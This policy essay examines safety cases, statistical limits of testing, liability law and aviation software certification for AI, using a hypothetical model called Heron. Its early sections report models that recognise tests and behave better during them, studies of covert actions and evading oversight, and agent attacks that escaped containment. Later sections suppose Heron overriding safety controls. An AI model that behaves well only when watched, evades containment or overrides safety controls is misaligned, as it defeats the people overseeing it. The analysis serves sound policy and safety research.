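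After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million.

The argument in a safety case can greatly reduce the testing required. By the same rule, Heron's developer would need 300 million clean trials to support its claim of 1 in 100 million directly. If it splits the claim, it needs only 300,000 clean trials of Heron and 3,000 planted deceptions, all caught by the monitor. Each bound has 95% confidence, which gives at least 90% for the pair. However, splitting the claim depends on an assumption that may be false.

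Catastrophic risks are far harder to bound. If Heron performs a billion tasks a year, any one of which could cause a catastrophe, and the regulator allows a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the rate per task must be below 1 in 100 trillion. Showing this would take 300 trillion trials without a catastrophe, or more than nine years of testing at a million trials a second. Safeguards outside the model would reduce the number of trials needed, but only if the developer can show that they work when the model fails.

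Even the smaller numbers are harder to reach than they look. Ten thousand rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent requests. If the developer retrains Heron to fix a failure, the result is a different model and the count of trials starts again. Testers also have to notice each failure, and a successful deception looks the same to them as a trial with no failure.

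Testers can also use red teams, which look for failures deliberately and find them much faster than random sampling would. But if a red team finds nothing, the rule of three no longer applies, because the team didn't draw its attempts from ordinary use. The regulator learns that the team couldn't break Heron in the time it had, which is useful but can't be converted into a failure rate.

### Models that recognise a test

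The bound holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. If 1 in 1,000 real tasks is of a kind they never tried, and Heron fails all of them, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, however many tests it has passed.

Testing provides weaker evidence about a model that can recognise tests, because the model may behave well only during them. Suppose Heron recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 3 million trials without a failure, only 300,000 are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. If Heron recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

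Current models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

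A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions such as withholding relevant information from users. Their rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Further experiments showed that models misbehaved less when they believed this, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use, though it is hard to say how much.

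Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have suspected this more often without writing it down. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and seen no flagrant misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further work. A regulator who received that result in a safety case would be right to give it little weight.

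Bad test results are still informative when a model may know it is being tested, because a model that misbehaves even then is a poor candidate for release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor on deception and on asking permission before it acted, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Good behaviour in such tests is much weaker evidence, and this asymmetry is the best argument for wanting evidence from inside the model.

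### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that making such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult.

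The documentation would cover the steps taken to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, the sandboxes (sealed environments) that contain the model, and live monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that block progress. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

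卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes an internal review process at OpenAI. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case would write a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the training run. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument. After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause and publish its findings.

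These guidelines are a company's rules for itself, and an executive's veto is much weaker than a regulator's. As reported, they rely on behaviour, containment and procedure, and don't require anyone to explain the model's internals. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. thezvi would welcome them but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

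OpenAI has since gone somewhat further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Later that month, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for the industry, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards whenever their models pass a capability threshold.

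This proposal is close to affirmative safety, but nobody has said who would enforce it. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its own perplexity figures with internal code that outsiders can't check, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. A developer could hardly be trusted to use such figures to decide whether the rule applies to it.

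### Published safety cases

Developers have published a few documents that resemble safety cases, and the easiest argument to make in one is that the model is too weak to cause the harm. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested Google's models and others on five tasks that involve evading oversight and eleven that involve reasoning about their own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tasks almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. None of the models showed a worrying level of either ability.

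A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. This argument doesn't require interpretability, but it stops working as models improve. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, no developer can claim that the best models are incapable of evading containment.

Once a model is capable enough to do harm, the developer has to argue that it wouldn't or that safeguards would stop it. Anthropic made both kinds of argument in an October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It relied on alignment tests, limits to what the model could do covertly, and monitoring inside the company, and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and broadly accepted the conclusion, though not all of the reasoning. Anthropic's wording is a sensible way to report uncertainty, but a regulator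 couldn't tell from it whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. But signatories decide what counts as acceptable, whereas Wasil and colleagues would leave that to the regulator.

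### Whether a proof standard would be a ban

The obvious objection is that a law requiring developers to prove safety would ban frontier models. Nobody can prove that Heron will never deceive anyone, and no feasible amount of testing can establish a rate as low as 1 in 100 trillion. On this view, if the law is going to prohibit frontier models, legislators should say so and vote on it.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, the lawyers Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) raised a similar complaint about softer wording in the draft Act, which told providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", with regard to the state of the art. They argued that this duty is unworkable, especially if courts read it narrowly. A developer can nearly always do more, such as run another round of tests or wait another month, so it can't tell when it has done enough. Applied to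 interpretability, the duty would be endless, because there will always be another feature of Heron to study. They preferred a standard of reasonableness, which weighs the burden of a further precaution against the harm it would prevent, as courts do in negligence cases. Under the final Act, the remaining risk must be judged acceptable, but designers must still reduce risks as far as "technically feasible".

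A risk threshold allows some risk, and a developer that gets below it can stop. But to meet a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs evidence that the examiner will accept. If the examiner requires statistical confidence, the most capable models fail and the law effectively bans them. If the examiner accepts expert judgement, some of them pass, but the outcome depends more on the choice of experts than on the number in the statute.

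Matching the required evidence to the danger a model poses helps more. A regulator could accept proof that a model is too weak to be dangerous, require tested safeguards for dangerous models, and require evidence from a model's internals only when the model might defeat those safeguards. It could also require a staged release. Heron's maker might start with a few business customers, and if 300,000 real tasks pass without a detected failure, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for similar customers. Because this evidence comes from real use, it removes much of the worry about artificial tests. Staged release works well for learning about frequent, minor failures but very poorly for learning about catastrophes, so the objection still largely applies to them.

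Some people who want AI development to slow down dislike the approach for the opposite reason. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements and, under heavy commercial pressure, to approve models they should have stopped. He also worries that the rule would apply too late, because thieves can steal a dangerous model before the company deploys it.

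Westover prefers rules that don't depend on judging a particular model, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power companies use for that research. An inspector could check compliance with either rule without understanding how a model works. But these rules would restrict safe models as much as dangerous ones, and a developer that made progress in understanding its models would get no credit for it.

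## Liability for harms from models nobody can explain

Liability law could encourage interpretability without requiring it. A licensing agency has to decide in advance what evidence a developer must produce, whereas a court decides who should pay after someone has been hurt. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out what its model might do, and it can use whatever method works best for the money.

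Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed this idea furthest. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argues that the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which steps make a model safe. If a developer thinks releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil wants the developer to wait, perhaps six months, for better interpretability tools. But a developer will only wait if it expects victims to win in court, which is harder when nobody can explain the model.

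### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a family lets Heron run their home. One night Heron raises the limit on an electric heater, and the house burns down. To win a negligence claim in an American court, the family must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the fire. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, that they would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not building Heron doesn't count. The family could argue that the developer should have trained Heron differently, but they would need an expert to show that different training would have prevented the fire, and even the developer may not know whether it would have.

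Causation is just as hard to prove. The heater may have had a faulty sensor, or the company that made the home-control app may have given Heron bad instructions. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) predicts that opacity will remain one of the biggest obstacles to victims proving causation, whether liability depends on fault or on a defect. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* adds that several companies usually contribute to an AI system, which makes it hard to hold any one of them liable.

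Product liability law gives the family only limited help. American manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a bad weld in a heater, but every copy of Heron is the same, so the family would have to allege a design defect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the law on design defects has moved back towards negligence, and a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

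California's AB 316, which legislators passed in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay $812.02. The California law leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged, and PolicyRisk's *AB 316* notes that defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

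Negligence law may give developers more reason to use interpretability tools as the tools improve. In a 1932 American case, a court faulted tugboat owners for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry didn't use them. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws on that case to argue that AI developers have a duty to act on available safety logs and risk assessments. The same reasoning could apply to interpretability. If a cheap scan would have revealed Heron's fault, a developer that skipped it might be negligent even if no rival used one. This threat is weak for now because nobody has a scan that reliable.

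### Strict liability and limited assets

Under strict liability, the family wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law makes people pay for the harm these activities cause even if they took reasonable precautions. This rule covers uncommon activities that stay highly dangerous even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks courts could apply it to AI systems that nobody can predict or control, but that would be a big step for judges, and a legislature could do it more clearly. The family would still have to prove that Heron caused the fire.

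A strictly liable developer gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. Let C be the cost of some interpretability work, Δp the resulting fall in the probability of an accident, H the harm from that accident, and A the most the developer can pay. The work benefits society if

C < Δp × H

but it benefits the developer only if

C < Δp × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the work lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.001, it is worth up to $1 billion to society. But a developer that can pay only $100 billion has reason to spend no more than $100 million. If the work costs $300 million, the developer will skip it even though society would have come out $700 million ahead. Heron's developer is smaller, and if it could pay $5 billion, it would stop at $5 million. All these figures assume that victims always win. If opacity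 causes them to lose half their cases, the developer's incentive halves too.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if its assets could not cover the damages it might owe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that parties disregard liability beyond their assets. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums spread the expected loss over time, so a developer pays for the risk before any disaster. The law has to require the insurance because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against damages it would never pay.

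Suppose Heron's developer must carry $10 billion of liability insurance. If its interpretability work convinces the insurer that the yearly probability of a full payout has fallen by 0.001, the fair premium falls by $10 million a year. But an insurer that can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one will charge the same for both, so the developer gets the discount only for evidence that outsiders can check.

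Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. Weil would like the required cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and would forbid training or deployment until the developer had found an insurer. Insurers would then act as a kind of licensing agency, but would lose money when they approved a dangerous model.

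### Punitive damages for disasters that didn't happen

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a new kind of punitive damages for harms too large to insure. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, the developer would also pay for the catastrophe it risked.

In the interview he imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per death, the total is $81 billion. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so courts would spread this amount over smaller accidents. If the system were expected to cause ten of them, each award would include about $8.1 billion on top of ordinary compensation. Heron's developer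 couldn't pay even one such award, so it would still need insurance.

The size of an award would depend on whether preventing the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. If Heron raised the heater's limit because it confused Celsius with Fahrenheit, fixing that error would hardly affect the risk of extinction. If Heron had learned to override safety controls whenever they interfered with its task, fixing that could reduce the risk a great deal. A jury would need to know which happened, and evidence from inside the model might be the only good way to find out. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better if interpretability methods did too.

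Weil expects opposing experts to give juries different estimates of the risk. He thinks the awards can be imprecise as long as they aren't systematically too high or too low. That standard is reasonable for car accidents, where insurers have plenty of data, but it is hard to see how anyone would detect a bias in juries' estimates of extinction risk.

Existing law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to compensatory damages, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. He also accepts that his plan would deter poorly if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first, and that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger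 risk.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to relying on tort law at all. It warns that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first substantive standards for AI, and that the uncertainty would affect the whole economy. Strict liability partly answers this objection, because the court wouldn't have to decide how a careful developer would have trained Heron, though it would still have to settle causation and damages.

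### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier for victims to claim compensation and doesn't require them to prove fault. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If Heron went on sale on 1 December 2026, the 1985 rules would apply until the developer substantially modified it.

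The family must prove that Heron was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The developer therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that nobody expected Heron's behaviour.

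To get evidence, the family first has to make its claim plausible, for instance with a log showing that Heron raised the limit minutes before the fire. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence where necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. It can also order the developer to present the evidence in a form the family can easily understand. The developer has to disclose only evidence it already has. It may have to compile new documents from existing records, but probably wouldn't have to run new experiments on Heron's internals.

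The court presumes that Heron was defective if the developer fails to disclose, if Heron broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction, like a glass bottle exploding in normal use. Once the family has established a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If the EU made interpretability a mandatory safety requirement, a developer that ignored it could face a presumption of defect in every related case.

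Another presumption applies when a case is too complex to prove even after disclosure. The family must face "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and must show that a defect, or its causal link to the fire, is likely. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text give as examples machine learning and cases where a claimant would have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". The family doesn't have to explain what makes Heron so hard to understand. This doesn't reverse the burden of proof, because the family must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

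Interpretability would help the developer most at that stage. If the developer can trace Heron's decision to a false temperature reading, it may persuade the court that the sensor was at fault. If it can't explain the decision, it has little evidence to offer except its test results. But tracing the decision could also prove the family right, so a developer can't know beforehand which side its research will help.

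The developer also has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the developer knew. If a published interpretability method would have found Heron's fault, the defence fails even if the developer never tried that method. The test covers the whole period in which Heron remains under the developer's control, so a method published a year after release could count. Each published advance makes the defence harder to use, which benefits victims but gives developers a reason to keep their best methods secret. Member states can remove the defence for certain products.

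The directive forbids contracts and national laws from limiting a manufacturer's liability, but it can't make a bankrupt company pay. It also entitles only individuals to compensation, for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It mostly excludes property and data used for professional purposes.

### A withdrawn directive and a renewed debate

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes it as an attempt to make fault and causation easier to prove, partly by requiring disclosure. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system to do harm. According to *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), the maker of a high-risk system could avoid this presumption by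 showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. This exception would have given makers a fairly direct incentive to build explainable systems. In February 2025, however, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Attacks by AI agents on outside organisations during testing revived the debate in 2026. At a summit in Dublin that October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament disagreed, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that these members see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses without full protection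 when a big company's experiment causes harm.

A company like Hugging Face couldn't claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can. It would have to rely on national law, which may require it to prove the developer's fault without the help of the directive's presumptions. Regulators can impose fines under the AI Act, but these don't compensate the victim.

### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

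A safe harbour would reduce developers' liability if they pass an audit or can show that they understand their model. California nearly created one with SB 813. The bill's March 2025 version would have provided a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage caused by certified models, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that companies using certified models would have a reason not to examine the models' dangers, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

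The bill's author then agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. By June 2026 the bill no longer included that presumption either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version whose only mention of liability was a provision that failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability.

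The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no safe harbour. In the text reproduced by GovBuddy, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find the developer liable. This provision adds little to existing law, because courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025. Few developers will have such an audit before January 2028, the state's deadline for setting the criteria for its auditors.

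A stronger safe harbour might reward interpretability, but it would have to leave some liability in place. If a certificate removed all liability, the developer would spend only enough to get the certificate. A legislature could instead exempt developers from punitive damages only, provided they pass a demanding test, such as finding planted flaws in a model. Victims could still claim compensation, and the developer would still have a reason to prevent accidents.

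### When knowledge creates liability

A developer may prefer not to look inside its model, because its findings can be used against it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes legal advice that discourages companies from putting dangers in writing, and cites the *Grimshaw* case, a lawsuit over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as an example of the risk. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

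The incentive to avoid interpretability research can be strong even when the research works. Suppose the research lowers the probability of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.9%. Expected damages fall from $10 million to $9 million. But if the research also leaves emails showing that the developer knew of the danger, and juries triple the award as a result, expected damages rise to $27 million. The developer is $17 million worse off, not counting the cost of the research. The calculation improves a great deal if the developer can fix what it finds, but interpretability tools can locate a problem without providing a way to correct it.

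Courts can reduce the advantage of ignorance by treating a company as knowing what it should have known. *Operational Agency* cites cases in which courts treat sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal and hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. This approach works well for crash tests but much less well for interpretability, because experts disagree about what a reasonable examination of Heron would find.

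Strict liability works better here because the developer owes compensation whether or not it knew of the danger. Weil's version would also drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so a developer couldn't avoid those damages by staying ignorant.

Legislators can also require developers to investigate and keep records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) credits nuclear regulation with preventing "strategic overlooking" of risks, and argues that documentation can reduce a responsible developer's liability. A company with a duty to keep records can't protect itself by having none, but it could still choose tests that are unlikely to find anything, unless someone else chooses them.

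American courts refuse to accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A legislature could give similar protection to interpretability findings that a developer promptly reports to a regulator. Under negligence law, this protection might deprive the family of their best evidence against Heron's maker. They would need that evidence much less under strict liability, so the two reforms work better together.

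## How aviation and other industries require analyzable software

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its maker has to give aviation regulators evidence that the software on board will do what it should. This is about as close as existing law comes to requiring verifiable software.

### A general rule and a recognised standard

American and European rules for large aircraft require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show such a low rate by testing, because the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night. Regulators therefore translate the target into a level of confidence in how the developer built the software, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained in a reply to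 comments on a proposal it then withdrew.

Developers usually establish that confidence by following DO-178C, a standard that an international committee completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it as one acceptable way to comply. A developer may propose another method, but would have to persuade the regulator that it is as good.

When the law sets a general rule and a standard sets out the detail, engineers can update the detail without new legislation. They can still be slow to do so, as the version that DO-178C replaced dated from 1992. EASA plans the same arrangement for AI. Its terms of reference list the aviation regulations it intends to amend, along with the technical specifications and acceptable means of compliance under them.

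DO-178C bases the work it requires on the worst effect a failure could have. Structural coverage, in the last column, measures how much of the code the tests exercise.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition shown to affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement run |
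| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Underrating the severity of a failure can be fatal. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, a flight-control function, as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes, even though the code did what its requirements specified.

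DO-178C lists work for the developer to do, but doesn't assign software a failure rate at any level. The best evidence that this work is enough is aviation's good safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore overstates what the standard does when it treats DO-178 as proof that highly complex systems can meet verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds, which it says AI regulation lacks.

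### Tracing code to a purpose

Under DO-178C, developers of critical software must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

The ground spoilers on an early Airbus A320 are an example. These wing panels destroy lift after landing so that the brakes can grip. Under a simplified version of the rule, they extended if the pilot had armed them (A) and either both main landing gear legs were carrying weight (B) or the wheels were spinning fast (C). An engineer can find the line of code that computes "A and (B or C)" and name the requirement it serves.

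The developer then writes tests from the requirements and measures their coverage. Running each statement once would take only a test or two here. Level A calls for modified condition/decision coverage, which is much stricter. For each condition, there must be a pair of tests in which changing that condition alone changes the outcome. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

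| Test | A: armed | B: weight on both legs | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so one with 20 conditions might need only 21 tests, while testing every combination would take over a million.

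Four tests can miss errors that eight would catch. If a programmer wrote "A and exactly one of B and C" by mistake, the code would pass all four with full coverage but fail on a normal landing, when both legs carry weight and the wheels are spinning. A test based on the requirement for a normal landing would catch this, which is why DO-178C derives tests from requirements and uses coverage to find what those tests missed.

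Test coverage doesn't help if the requirement is wrong. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in wind and rain, touching down on one leg first, with its wheels sliding on water. The software would open the spoilers only if both main legs carried weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough. Neither condition was met, so the spoilers stayed shut for about nine seconds. The software had applied its rule correctly, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

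### Proof, and languages that make it easier

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal verification. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers still have to run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about code doesn't rule out a faulty chip.

These methods work on real aircraft software. In 2003 researchers used a French tool called Astrée to prove that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, which had 132,000 lines of C, was free of errors such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary PC. It was feasible partly because the program didn't use recursion, in which a function calls itself, or request extra memory while running. Both practices make it hard for a tool to work out in advance what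 a program might do.

Programmers who follow MISRA C, a set of coding rules that the British motor industry first published in 1998, give up these features and many others. In SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language, programmers also write down what each procedure should achieve, and SPARK's tools try to prove that the code achieves it. Early versions of SPARK banned pointers, which are variables that hold the address of other data, because when two parts of a program have pointers to the same data, one can silently change data the other is using. Since about 2020 SPARK has allowed pointers, because its tools can now analyse them if the code follows strict rules about which pointer may change the data.

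There is little evidence that these restrictions improve software. In a 2008 study of television software, Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen compared violations of MISRA C's rules with known faults. Only a minority of the rules located faults better than chance, and code with more violations tended to have fewer faults. They warned that enforcing the whole standard could have made the software less reliable, because every edit made to comply may introduce a new fault. But they didn't measure how much easier the rules make programs to analyse.

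SPARK's results look much better. Peter Amey of Praxis, the company that developed SPARK, reported in 2002 that a British review of software for the C-130J military transport found about a tenth as many remaining errors in SPARK code as in ordinary Ada. Praxis also built a small access-control system for the US National Security Agency, writing about 10,000 lines in 260 person-days, and researchers later found only a handful of errors in it. But Praxis was reporting on its own product, and no equally skilled team built the same system without SPARK for comparison.

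### Why a neural network doesn't fit

Heron's developer could trace the short program that does its arithmetic back to requirements, but couldn't do the same for the model's weights, because nobody chose the weights to meet requirements.

Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. Heron could therefore reach full coverage by answering a single prompt, such as "hello".

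*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem to determinism. It says that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a neural network trained on data does not satisfy this assumption. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, give a better explanation. They write that a trained network responds consistently, but its logic comes from correlations in data rather than from requirements people wrote. Chatbots usually add some randomness when choosing words, but a developer can switch that off, and the weights will be just as hard to trace.

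### What aviation regulators accept so far

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training. The developer must define the conditions the system will work in, show that its data represent them, and test the finished model on separate data. EASA also wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within those conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach the agency suggests, dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking each one. A landing aid that depends on six quantities, each split into ten ranges, has a million boxes, which a computer can check. But if Heron's vocabulary has 100,000 words, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 words, so no developer could check them all this way.

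EASA also requires explanations, both for the engineers and inspectors who examine a model and for the pilots who use it. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects additional safety measures instead where full insight into a model's internal logic isn't achievable. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions.

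For now, regulators mostly keep neural networks out of the most safety-critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain no level A or B items. The components must also be trained before use, on examples with known answers. EASA's first formal proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA told Halldale that the framework would initially limit how critical AI systems can be and would stop safety-related ones from learning in service.

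These rules aren't final. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation that might operate with no person present, but concept papers aren't binding.

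The industry's own standard is unfinished too. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing it since 2019, as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model.

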